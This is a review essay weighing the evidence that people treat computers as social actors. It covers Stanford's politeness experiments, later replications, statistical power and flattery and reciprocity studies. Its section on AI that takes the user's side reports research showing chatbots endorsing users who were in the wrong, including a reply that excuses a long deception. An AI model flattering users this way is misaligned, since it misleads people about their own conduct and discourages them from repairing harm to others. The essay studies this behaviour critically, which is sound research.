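# How reliable is the evidence that people treat machines as social actors?

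## The claim that people treat machines as social actors, and how to judge the evidence

Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) is a research programme in psychology and communication that began at Stanford University in the early 1990s. Its founder, Clifford Nass, and his colleagues held that people apply to computers the social rules they use with one another, such as politeness, reciprocity and gender stereotypes, even though they know a computer is a machine. Designers of chatbots, robot tutors and virtual therapists have since relied on this idea. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, judged that it underlies most research on agents, which are computer programs, chatbots, virtual characters or robots that take a role a person could take. Anyone trying to predict whether people will follow an AI system, correct it, switch it off or grow attached to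 it will soon come across the CASA experiments, often presented as settled fact.

### Origin and method

In November 1992 Nass gave a Stanford seminar titled *Computers Are Social Actors*. He reported laboratory experiments in which experienced computer users judged machines by social rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". Two years later Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber published a paper under the same title, best known for the finding that people rate a computer more kindly when that computer asks for the rating. Nass also worked with Byron Reeves, a department colleague. According to Dourish's review of their book, *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996), the two had previously studied viewers' responses to television and users' responses to computers separately. The book drew on thirty-five studies and summarized its thesis as "media equal real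 life". In 2000 Nass and Moon reviewed the computer experiments in *Machines and Mindlessness* and gave the explanation that most later work has adopted.

Reeves and Nass described a simple method for turning research on how people treat each other into research on how they treat computers. The researcher picks a finding, for example that people like those who praise them, even when the praise is undeserved, and replaces "person" with "computer". The experiment changes in the same way, so praise that originally came from a human tutor now comes from a computer tutor. If the old pattern reappears, the rule holds for computers too. In a later book, quoted in The Noisy Channel's *Slouching Toward Creepiness* (2010), Nass said that the method could start from any social scientist's conclusion about "interacting with other people". Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities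 Be Human Personalities?*, applied it to the finding that people prefer others who resemble them. They gave a computer a "personality" built from a few cues, tested it on 48 people, and concluded that people respond to such a personality in the same way as to a human one.

The method controls laboratory conditions well. Everyone uses the same machine and sees the same material, and only one thing differs between the groups, so a difference in their answers must come from that one thing or from chance. But both groups face a computer, and neither faces a person. The researcher therefore compares the difference between the groups with a published result about people, which came from other participants, another task and often another scale. That comparison can show that the two effects point in the same direction, but not that they are equally large, however often the experiment succeeds.

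### The strong claim and the weak claim

Reeves and Nass nonetheless claimed more than a shared direction, writing that "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." They reported the effect in children, students, business people and technology experts. They allowed that people can suppress this response by thinking, but only with effort and not for long. The book's publisher, CSLI Publications, went further and described interactions with media as "identical" to real social relationships.

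The claim that people treat machines as social actors has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that people respond to machines as they respond to people, automatically and whatever their experience. The weak version is that social cues from a machine shift people's responses in the same direction as they would if they came from a person, but perhaps by less. A social cue is a feature people associate with other people, such as a voice, a face, a name, praise or small talk.

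One experiment can support the weak claim and contradict the strong one. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) gave forty psychology students a mock job interview over an audio link. Every student heard the same ten recorded questions, in a voice filtered so that it could pass for a person or a machine. Half the students believed that a person was interviewing them, and half believed that a computer program was. The interviewer then accepted or rejected each student for the job. As the weak claim predicts, accepted students rated the interviewer as more sociable and likeable than rejected students did, whether they believed it was a person or a program.

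A hidden camera recorded something else. Students who believed in a human interviewer smiled during 13% of the questions, against 8% for the supposed computer, and they filled silences during 47% of the questions, against 28%. Under the strong claim the label should have made no difference. (The ratings are the shakier half of this result. With so few students the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the label on them, as Aharoni and Fridlund acknowledge.)

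The distinction matters for prediction. A designer can infer from evidence for the weak claim that a friendlier chatbot will probably get better ratings than a curt one. The designer can't infer from it whether people will obey the chatbot as they would a manager, or mind switching it off as they would mind hanging up on a friend.

### What "mindless" means

Nass and Moon took the idea of mindlessness from social psychology. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) used three field experiments to test whether people who comply with a request attend to what it means. In the best known, someone asked to go first at a photocopier and gave the empty reason that they had to make copies. When the favour was small, people agreed about as readily as they did for a real reason. They seemed to recognise the form of a polite request and act on that.

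Nass and Moon made the same argument about computers. People have social scripts, which are remembered sequences of behaviour for familiar situations such as ordering a drink at a bar. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) quotes Nass and Moon as calling a response mindless "to the extent that" people apply scripts for human interaction to a computer and ignore the signs that it is not a social being. Someone who says "thank you" to a ticket machine is following the script for being served, even though they would say, if asked, that the machine doesn't appreciate it. Reeves and Nass attributed the habit to evolution, arguing that for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain never needed a way to tell the difference.

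A summary from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies*, defines "mindful anthropomorphism" as a thoughtful, sincere belief that an animal or object has human characteristics. In a 1992 seminar abstract, Nass said that computer-sophisticated people "exhibit anthropomorphism". But by 1996 he and Reeves called anthropomorphism rare and denied that it explained their results, since their participants used computers daily and insisted afterwards that they would never spare a computer's feelings. Nass and Moon also rejected it as an explanation.

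The two accounts lead to different predictions. If people are kind to a machine because they believe it has feelings, then explaining how it works should make them less kind. If they are kind out of habit, the explanation should change little, but time to think might change a lot. *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) reports an experiment designed to distinguish the two accounts, which varied whether a health website had a human-like character and how interactive it was. People evaluated the site in human terms without consciously attributing humanness to it, which favoured the mindless account. Monti et al. (2026) apply the same reasoning to Replika, a companion chatbot whose users may treat it socially while fully aware that it is a machine. On this view, researchers can learn rather little about how users will behave from whether they say the chatbot is only a program.

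The mindless account also has a weakness, because a failed experiment rarely counts against it. Nass and Moon required that a machine show "enough cues" to seem worthy of a social response, and Gambino and colleagues concede that nobody can say in general how many are enough. The machine must also seem to be the source of what it communicates rather than a channel for someone else's message. When an experiment finds no effect, a defender can reply that there were too few cues or that the participants were thinking too carefully. Gambino and colleagues suggest the second explanation for several studies that challenged CASA, but they prefer a third, that people have by now learned separate scripts for machines and follow those mindlessly. This may well be true, but a theory that allows for both human-like and machine-specific treatment rules out very little unless researchers say beforehand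 which they expect.

### Terms for weighing the studies

A standardised effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, had 130 students discuss a survival puzzle by text with a partner whose replies were scripted. Students who believed the partner was a person made an average of 11.9 remarks that dealt with the relationship, such as compliments, advice or sarcasm, compared with 2.8 among those who believed it was a program. Dividing the difference of 9.1 by the typical spread of about 7.4 gives a d of roughly 1.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random member of the other group 56% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. At 0.8,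 this rises to 71%.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The first politeness experiment in *The Media Equation* divided 22 people into two groups. With 11 people per group, a study has about a 20% chance of detecting a medium effect under the usual two-sided test. An 80% chance requires 64 people per group for a medium effect and nearly 400 for a small one. Low power also inflates the effect sizes of significant results. With 11 people per group, the observed difference must reach a d of about 0.9 to be significant, so every significant result looks large, whatever the true effect.

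A direct replication repeats a study with the same procedure and measures, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure, machine or measure. Heyselaar repeated the 1994 politeness study, describing the work as the first direct replication, and found no effect. An experiment on whether people are polite to smartphones is a conceptual replication. Conceptual replications can show that an effect extends to new settings, but they are poor at exposing a false effect. If ten teams each change the machine and four find nothing, nobody can tell whether those four machines were unsuitable or the effect never existed.

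A pooled estimate combines several studies into one average and gives the larger ones more weight. Suppose three studies find effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with 40, 100 and 400 participants. The plain average is 0.33, but weighting by sample size lowers it to 0.17. Heterogeneity is variation in the studies' true effects, separate from the differences that sampling chance produces in their results. A pooled effect of 0.3 could come from ten studies that all have a true effect near 0.3, or from five at 0.6 and five at zero. In the second case, none of the studies has a true effect near the average, so the average is a poor guide to how people will respond to another machine.

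### Five questions to ask of each finding

1. Has an independent team repeated it with an adequate sample? Gambino and colleagues count dozens of supporting studies by Nass and his co-workers in the late 1990s alone. Those studies share a method and often a laboratory, so their agreement could reflect a shared flaw as well as a real effect. What counts as adequate depends on the size of effect one expects, but two groups of eleven will rarely do.

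2. Does it show in behaviour or only in ratings? Shechtman and Horowitz's students rated the supposed program and the supposed person as equally expert, and then talked to them very differently. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that the label made no difference. Behaviour is not all of a piece either: a smile at a machine is weak evidence about whether someone will follow its instructions.

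3. Was there a human comparison? Aharoni and Fridlund noted that many CASA studies had none, and that studies which included one tended to find considerably weaker social behaviour towards the computer. Without a human comparison a finding can support the weak claim only. Even with one, it matters what the researchers compared. In both label experiments described above, the "person" was a recording or a script, which isolates the effect of believing in a human partner but leaves out most of what a real one would do.

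4. Did participants know that they faced a machine? The mindless account presupposes that they did. If a participant suspects that somebody in the next room is typing the answers, then politeness towards the "computer" is ordinary politeness. Shechtman and Horowitz questioned everyone afterwards and dropped 12 of their 142 original participants, ten of whom had doubted that their supposedly human partner was a person. That keeps the comparison clean, at the price of a slightly more trusting sample. Many studies do not check so carefully.

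5. Has anyone tested it with current AI systems and over time? The computer in the first politeness experiment showed text and buttons on a black-and-white screen, and people used it for one session. Since then both the machines and their users have changed. Gambino and colleagues note that household computer ownership in the United States rose from under 40% in 1997 to over 80% in 2016, and they cite studies of repeated use that point in opposite directions: trust in a smartphone agent grew over two months, while children's social responses to robots declined. Heyselaar suspects that the CASA effect belongs to technology that is still emerging. *One size fits all?* describes participants who were less considerate towards robots than towards people, and cautions robot researchers against leaning on older findings. Yet *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*,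 a study from 2026, still takes as its starting point that people treat computers like real people. A result from the 1990s could understate the response to a machine that holds a conversation, or overstate the response of someone who has talked to such machines every day for years.

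## Politeness towards computers

People usually give a kinder evaluation when the person asking is the one being evaluated. Reeves and Nass used their own book as an example. A reader would tell either of them on the telephone that it was fine, but might be less generous to another caller. They called the test of whether people show computers the same politeness a prototype of their work. It is a demanding test of the strong claim, because someone who knows that a computer has no feelings has no reason to give it a kinder answer.

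### The original experiment

Nass first published the experiment in 1994. *The Media Equation* describes 22 people in two groups, but the fullest account, *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), describes 30 Stanford undergraduates in three groups of ten.

Each student began with a tutoring session. The computer displayed twenty facts about American culture, for example that 43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date. After each fact, the student rated their prior knowledge of it on a three-point scale. The experimenter had explained that the computer would choose facts from a stock of a thousand to suit the student's knowledge, but everyone saw the same twenty in the same order. The story was meant to make students feel they were interacting with the computer and not just reading from it.

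Students then took a multiple-choice test of twelve questions, which the computer had supposedly drawn at random from five thousand. One asked what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. Students wrongly believed that every question had a correct answer. The computer told each student that they had answered eight questions correctly, the same eight for everyone, and then went through the test item by item, praising its own teaching. A typical message told the student that the facts had been very useful for this question and that "this computer performed extremely well." The design depends on this self-praise because it makes clear which opinion would be polite.

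Finally, the students rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Ten used the computer that had taught them, ten used an identical computer in another room, and ten used paper. The researchers had removed nearly everything else that might prompt a social response. The computer had no voice or face, it never used the student's name, and its messages avoided the word "I".

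Students who stayed at the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, and those who moved to the other computer gave it 4.5. The first group's ratings also varied less, with an average spread per adjective of 2.0 points against 2.5. The researchers took this as a further sign of white lies, since honest opinions tend to vary more than polite ones. The students who answered on paper were as frank as those who changed computers. A second study, with another thirty people and a computer that spoke, produced the same pattern.

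Chiasson (2004) reports in *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* that all the students later denied being polite and denied that where they answered had made any difference. CASA researchers read such denials as evidence that the politeness is automatic. But people who had not been polite would say the same thing, so the denials support that reading only if the difference in ratings is reliable.

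### What ten people per group can show

The published figures are enough to work out how large the effect was. The comparison gave a t statistic of 3.5. A t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the amount that such a difference typically varies by chance. With ten people in each group, multiplying t by √(1/10 + 1/10), or 0.447, turns it into a standardised effect size:

d = 3.5 × 0.447 ≈ 1.6

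That is twice the usual threshold for a large effect. It means that a random student from the same-computer group would give a higher rating than a random student from the other group about 87% of the time. Few people would expect such a strong response to a screen of text that calls itself "this computer". The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.6. (Heyselaar's summary gives the original p-value as below 0.001, but a t of 3.5 in groups this small works out at about 0.003. The result is significant either way.)

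With two groups of ten, t must exceed about 2.10 to be significant, so the smallest effect that the experiment could have detected was 2.10 × 0.447, or about 0.94. If the true effect were 0.5, the experiment would have had about an 18% chance of a significant result, and the estimates from significant results would have averaged around 1.2, more than twice the true effect.

A medium-sized effect and good luck do not fully explain the original results, however. A true effect of 0.5 would produce an estimate of 1.6 or more only about one time in fifty. The Stanford group also reported two successes, one with text and one with voice. If each had an 18% chance of success, both would succeed about 3% of the time. The published numbers fit either of two remaining explanations. Students in the early 1990s may really have responded strongly, or something besides chance may have helped, such as unpublished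 failures or analysis choices the researchers made after seeing the data.

### The direct replication

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* reports an experiment by Heyselaar that followed the original scripts and materials, including the twenty facts, the rigged test, the computer's self-praise and the 21 adjectives. It had 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect. After the scoring, 74 people rated the computer while still sitting at it, and 58 rated it on an identical computer in the next room.

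Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The effect size was −0.03, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The same-computer group's ratings were also no more alike than the other group's, with an average spread of 2.2 points compared with 2.1.

The 95% interval for the effect runs from about −0.37 to 0.31, which excludes both an effect near 1.6 and a medium one of 0.5. It doesn't exclude a small effect. If the true effect were 0.2, the replication would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it. But a small effect would not make the original experiment good evidence, because even if the effect were 0.31, an experiment with ten people per group would find a significant difference only about 10% of the time.

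Averaging the two studies, weighted by precision, would give a misleading pooled effect of about 0.14. Their estimates differ by 1.6, about three times what chance would typically produce between studies of these sizes. Either the true effect changed between the experiments or the first estimate was too high for reasons other than sampling error.

Heyselaar prefers the first explanation and concludes that the CASA effect is "short-lived", suggesting that chatbots and robots may stop producing social responses within a generation. The data don't establish this, because a single null result in 2022 could also mean that the effect never existed or was always smaller than first reported. The replication does undermine the claim by Reeves and Nass that all people respond socially to computers, automatically and regardless of experience. If that were true, thirty years of familiarity with computers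 should have made no difference.

There are several reasons to doubt the replication. Heyselaar suggests that because people now assume computers are connected, participants may have thought that the first computer would receive whatever they typed into the second, and may have been polite to both. The averages partly fit this explanation, since both Dutch groups scored close to the original's polite group (5.6) and well above its frank one (4.5). But they would also have scored that way if they had simply liked the tutorial, and comparing raw scores across thirty years and two countries is weak evidence. The scales may also differ, since Heyselaar used nine points and Chiasson describes the original as having ten.

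A paper questionnaire would have helped, because people wouldn't expect a computer to receive answers they wrote on paper. Heyselaar left out the original study's paper condition because people may answer differently on paper anyway, a problem Nass and colleagues had acknowledged. That is a fair reason not to rely on paper alone, but without the paper condition the study could not test the networking explanation.

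The participants and the machine were different too. The Dutch sample was three-quarters female, with an average age of about 23, and used a modern Dell computer with a 24-inch screen. The facts were still about American teenagers and their proms, a subject presumably less familiar to participants in Nijmegen than to those at Stanford. None of these differences would obviously make people less polite, and a response that is supposed to be universal should occur despite them.

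A more important limitation is that neither experiment had a person teach the students and then ask them to rate the teaching. If Dutch students are as frank with a tutor as they are about her to somebody else, the equal ratings of 5.7 would match how they treat people and would be consistent with the strong claim. This isn't very likely, but the replication can't exclude it. Aharoni and Fridlund did compare a supposed person with a supposed computer, using mock job interviews. Students deferred more to the "human" and tried harder to appease it. The researchers concluded that the computer "did not merit equivalent social status."

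### Tests with other machines

Other researchers have tested the same basic idea with different machines. Two early studies used small computers. In one of them, *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002) had 25 people carry out seven tasks on one of four handheld computers or a smartphone, then counted the likes and dislikes they named about the device. People named fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, the opposite of politeness. Their performance on the tasks explained their opinions much better than the device's presence did. The study gives little support for politeness, though with 25 people spread over five devices it is also only weak evidence of rudeness.

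Chiasson adapted the tutoring task for 39 children aged 10 to 12 and 33 university students, replacing facts about American culture with facts about animals. Half the participants gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them and half on paper. The adults' overall ratings barely differed, at 3.70 out of 5 on the computer and 3.65 on paper. Their ratings of the computer itself differed more, at 3.86 and 3.68, a d of about 0.4. With 16 or 17 adults per group, that difference is far from significant, and the experiment had less than a 30% chance of detecting a medium effect. The adult results therefore don't show politeness, but they aren't good evidence against it.

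The children rated the computer higher when they answered on it than when they answered on paper (4.49 against 4.03, a d of about 1). The result is clear enough statistically, but the other three scales, which covered the tutoring, the scoring and the children's own feelings, showed no significant difference. Some of the difference may also come from the pleasure of answering on a screen. Chiasson, who also tested praise and team membership, found little evidence overall that children respond to computers as the media equation predicts.

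Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) ran the test with robots. After a short conversation with a robot, 107 people rated it. The same robot asked for the rating in one group, a different robot in the second and a tablet computer in the third. The researchers expected the first group to give the kindest ratings but did not find this. With about 36 people per group, the experiment had slightly better than an even chance of detecting a medium effect, so its null result is more informative than Chiasson's but less informative than Heyselaar's.

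Heyselaar also counts two conceptual replications as successes. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula (2010) extended the idea to websites, and Carolus and colleagues (2018) tested whether people are polite to smartphones. The most detailed recent case for politeness is Schneider's (2022) *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, a dissertation from the University of Würzburg in Germany. It reports four experiments with 407 people. The first tests politeness, and the others deal mainly with team membership, gender stereotypes and reciprocity.

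In the politeness experiment, 131 students talked to an Amazon Echo, a loudspeaker with a built-in voice assistant, in a laboratory furnished somewhat like a living room. The device asked them 25 questions about student life, supposedly to build a guide for newcomers. It then thanked them, apologised because it might have misunderstood their answers, or blamed them for giving answers that made no sense. Immediately afterwards, it asked them to rate it aloud from one to seven in response to twelve questions, such as "How polite was I?" The students then moved to a desktop computer and filled in a long questionnaire that ended with the same twelve ratings. Schneider excluded 31 students because of technical errors and analysed the remaining 100.

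Averaged over the three kinds of feedback, students rated the device 4.94 when they gave their ratings aloud to it and 4.71 when they gave them on the desktop computer. The difference was statistically significant but modest, at about 0.3 of the typical spread in ratings. It was larger for friendliness (4.91 against 4.48, or nearly half the spread), and there was no difference for competence. Ratings given aloud also varied less, as the original researchers had found for ratings given on the same computer.

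Schneider sees this as the same politeness that people show a human interviewer. It may be, but the two sets of ratings differed in more than which machine collected them. Everyone answered the device first, aloud and straight after the feedback, then typed their second ratings on the desktop computer after a series of other questions. People may avoid extreme numbers when they speak them without a scale in front of them, which would make spoken ratings more alike whether or not anyone was being polite. Opinions may also have become less strong with time. Having the students type both ratings would have dealt with the first problem, and reversing the order for half of them would have dealt with the second.

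The competence ratings don't fit the politeness account well, since a polite person would presumably flatter a device's ability as well as its manners. Schneider explains that students took the apology at face value and rated the apologetic device as less competent when it asked. Competence ratings in that group were indeed lower on the device (4.88) than on the desktop computer (5.16). But in the group that the device had blamed, where this explanation doesn't apply, the two ratings were nearly the same (4.72 and 4.69).

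The experiment also found that students whom the device blamed rated its performance 1.19 points lower than those whom it thanked, even though it had asked both groups the same questions in the same way. Schneider describes this as punishment for rudeness. A simpler explanation could be annoyance at a wasted session, because the device had also told the blamed students that it would throw their answers away. The apologetic device, which reported a problem politely, scored in between and did not differ reliably from either of the others, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

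### Politeness in surveys

Survey researchers had a practical reason to care whether people treat computers as social actors. People tend to make themselves look better to an interviewer, admitting to less drug use and claiming to vote more. They do this less when they take the survey on a computer, where they report more sensitive behaviour. That advantage could disappear if a few humanlike features led people to respond to the computer as they would to a person.

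Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger presented an experiment on this question in their 2001 paper *Social Presence in Web Surveys*. They sent 15,000 email invitations, and 3,047 people completed a web questionnaire of about 15 minutes. At several points, some respondents saw a photograph of a male researcher with a friendly greeting, some saw a female researcher, and the rest saw only the study's logo. Half of each group also received personal feedback, in which the computer used their name and repeated their earlier answers.

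Respondents admitted to an average of 3.30 out of seven embarrassing facts, such as using cocaine or not voting, in the chatty survey and 3.27 in the impersonal one. The photographs made no reliable difference to this score. Scores also did not change on two standard questionnaires that measure how far people present themselves in a flattering light. CASA researchers had used both questionnaires for similar purposes. With about 1,500 people on each side of the comparison, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.1.

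In line with one prediction, respondents expressed slightly more feminist views when they saw the woman (18.19 on a scale from 8 to 24) than when they saw the man (17.77), a d of about 0.12. Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that a picture of a woman may simply make respondents think of women, without making them want to please her. Contrary to expectation, those who saw the woman were the least likely to say that they had voted. The same team later added automated telephone interviews in *Humanizing Self-Administered Surveys* (2003), which Heyselaar lists among the studies that found no CASA effect.

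The survey differs from the politeness test because nobody rated the computer, and admitting to drug use is harder than giving a tutorial an extra point. The 20% response rate also means that the sample was far from representative, though it was much more varied than a group of psychology students. Still, the survey tests a direct prediction of the strong claim. If groups of ten students show politeness to a screen of plain text, three thousand people who see a face, a name and a thank-you should show some sign of it too.

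### Voice, novelty or sample size

The table compares the experiments that asked people to rate a machine. It includes the approximate effect size where a study gave enough figures to estimate one. Positive numbers mean that people gave kinder ratings when they answered on the machine they were rating.

| Study | Machine | People | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues, first study | Desktop, text | 10 per group | Identical computer, or paper | Kinder, 1.6 |
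| *Are People Polite to Computers?*, second study | Desktop, voice | 30 in all | As in the first study | Kinder |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Handheld or smartphone | 25 in all | Device absent | Less kind |
| Chiasson, adults | Desktop or handheld, text | 33 in all | Paper | Not significant, 0.4 for opinion of the computer |
| Chiasson, children | Desktop or handheld, text | 39 in all | Paper | Kinder on one scale of four, 1.0 |
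| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Robot | 107 in all | Different robot, or tablet | No effect found |
| Schneider | Smart speaker, voice | 100, each rating twice | Desktop computer | Kinder overall, 0.3; no difference for competence |
| Heyselaar | Desktop, text | 132 in all | Identical computer | No difference, −0.03 |

Voice does not explain why some studies found a politeness effect and others did not. It would explain Schneider's result and the second Stanford study, but the first Stanford study found its very large effect with text alone. Leichtmann and Nitsch also found no effect with robots that converse, which have at least as many social cues as a loudspeaker.

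Heyselaar's alternative, that people are polite only to machines that are still new to them, explains the findings no better. None of Goldstein's participants had used a handheld computer before, yet they were less kind with the device present. Conversation with a robot was also still unusual in 2020. Half of Schneider's students had never used a voice assistant, which fits the idea, but the analysis of experience did not test whether newcomers showed a larger gap between the two sets of ratings. Heyselaar also gives "a text-based chatbot in 2003" as an example of technology that had lost its novelty, but the reference is to the web and telephone surveys by Tourangeau's team, which involved no chatbot.

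Sample size accounts for more of the pattern. The effects of 1.0 and above come from groups of about ten to twenty people, where only a large difference could be significant. Schneider's larger experiment found an effect of about 0.3, and Heyselaar's detected none. Small samples don't always produce successes, as Goldstein's and Chiasson's adults show, but their estimates vary widely, and the dramatic ones are more likely to become famous. Schneider's and Heyselaar's results are compatible, because an effect of 0.3 lies just inside Heyselaar's interval. There may be a small effect in both experiments, or none in either, in which case the order and the spoken answers would explain Schneider's difference.

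The evidence on politeness therefore gives the strong claim very little support, and the weak claim only a small and uncertain effect. Schneider warns designers that a voice assistant may get flattering answers if it asks users to review it. Based on the Würzburg figures, the flattery would raise ratings by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, which could matter to a company comparing two versions of a product but would not hide a bad one. The same may not hold when people judge an AI system's work, since an error can have consequences for them.

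The experiment that made the finding famous had thirty participants, and a better one would simply be larger. If the effect is 0.3 standard deviations, researchers need about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. To find out whether people are less polite to a machine than to a person, they would also need a human tutor. There would then be four groups, with either a human or a machine as the tutor, and either the tutor or someone else asking participants about the tutor. If the politeness effect were 0.6 for human tutors and 0.3 for machines, each group would need about 350 participants, or 1,400 in total.

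## Flattery, reciprocity and self-disclosure

In the politeness experiments, the computer praised itself. In other CASA experiments, it praised the user, helped them with a task, or told them something about itself. People tend to respond in kind when another person does any of these things. Current AI systems constantly praise and help their users, so it matters more whether these older results hold than whether the politeness results do.

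### Flattery

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them feedback. One group received sincere praise, a second received flattery, which they knew was unrelated to their work, and a third received generic comments. The flattered group felt better than the generic group, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. They responded much like the sincere-praise group. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer has the same general effects as flattery from a person.

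The design's best feature is that the flattered participants knew the praise was empty. They had no reason to treat it as information about their ability, so something else must have caused the effect. The experiment is weaker in other respects. With about 14 people per group, it had roughly a one in four chance of detecting a medium effect, and it could easily have missed a real difference between sincere and empty praise. No group received flattery from a person, so the comparison with human flattery rests on earlier psychological research. Pleasant words can also lift someone's mood without any social relationship, as a horoscope does.

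Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004) tested whether flattery from a computer affects experienced users differently from inexperienced ones. Johnson and Gardner (2005) report in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* that most people in an informal survey expected experienced users to be less susceptible, because they would see the machine as a tool. But in the experiment, experienced users felt better after flattery and judged the computer's performance more favourably, while inexperienced users did not.

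This fits badly with Heyselaar's suggestion that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar. But an effect that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ, since the second result may just be noisier. The experienced users also tended to believe the computer was telling the truth. If they took the praise as accurate, their better mood can be explained without assuming they responded to the computer socially.

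In *How speech type and users' cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010), participants played a trivia game with a computer that spoke in a synthetic or a recorded human voice. They liked the human-voiced computer better and followed its suggestions more often, but flattery was no more effective in the human voice than in the synthetic one.

### AI that takes the user's side

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI chatbots to agree with users and flatter them, has produced much larger experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. Across 11 AI models, replies endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people's replies did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes in which the community had judged the user to be in the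 wrong.

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect a different amount of agreement from each. The strong claim has the same problem, because "as they respond to people" means little unless it is clear which people are meant.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference an endorsing reply made, in points on a seven-point scale.

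| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair meant agreeing that one should apologise, put things right or change one's behaviour. Participants also said they were more likely to return to the endorsing adviser with similar questions, by about 13% in the first and third experiments. These are all statements of opinion or intention. The closest measure to behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, in which 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply and 50% did so after an endorsing one.

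The effects are clear and far better established than any from 1997, although they were smallest where the conflict was real. They show that praise from a machine can change how people judge their own conduct, but not that people treated the AI as a person. An endorsing reply gives reasons why the user acted well, and a reader could find the same reasons convincing in an advice column. People could feel they were in the right, be unwilling to apologise and want to use the AI again while regarding it as a useful reference work.

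The experiment with labels comes closer to the question. Everyone read replies written by AI, but half the participants believed that a person had written theirs. The label made no detectable difference to how far the reply swayed them, which might look like support for the strong claim. Yet participants rated the supposed person higher on every measure of the relationship. The advantage was about 0.6 points for quality, trust in the adviser's competence and intention to return, and 1.1 points for trust in its integrity. People distinguished between the two advisers and took the same advice from both, presumably because the advice was the same. (The equality is also approximate. Judging by the published intervals, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point in the effect of endorsement.)

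Some of the AI's influence may even depend on it not seeming like a person. Participants who thought their adviser was more objective were swayed more by its endorsement, and many described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford University (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Few people would recognise that reply as flattery, whereas the flattered participants in 1997 knew they were being flattered.

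Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so the differences they found combine the effects of endorsement and criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) helps separate the two for ratings of the AI. Users rated an ordinary AI about the same as two deliberately flattering versions, but rated an "objective" version lower. The ordinary AI averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, while the objective one averaged 3.76 and 3.73. People may therefore mark down bluntness more than they reward extra flattery, or the ordinary AI may already flatter as much as users want.

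Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about flattery in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, in which 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect, perhaps because participants already knew. Warnings that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it (d between 0.1 and 0.2). The warnings did not reliably make people less sure of being right or more willing to repair the conflict.

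A small benefit remains possible, since the intervals for feeling in the right extend to 0.19 and 0.20, and the researchers had set 0.15 beforehand as the smallest effect worth detecting. Still, as in the 1997 study, knowing that the praise was unreliable did little to weaken its effect. Ibrahim and colleagues cite similar findings about insincere flattery between people.

The pleasure does not seem to be a novelty effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI over several weeks continued to feel good in the moment. But they did not gain the intellectual humility or the sense of connection to others that support from people typically brings. The evidence on human support again comes from earlier studies.

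### Reciprocity

Returning a favour takes effort, unlike accepting a compliment, so *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) measured how much work people did for a computer. Each of 76 people first used a computer that appeared to search the web for information they needed. The information was very useful for half of them and mediocre for the other half. They could then help a computer by comparing colours on its screen, supposedly so that it could build a palette to match human perception, and could stop whenever they liked. Half did this on the computer they had just used, and half on an identical one.

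People whom the computer had helped well made an average of 11.0 comparisons for that computer, against 5.9 for a different one, and spent 104 seconds on the task instead of 60. After poor help, people made more mistakes for the same computer than for a different one, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation. The design is good because, if changing computers merely interrupted people, the change should have reduced their effort after poor help as well as after good help.

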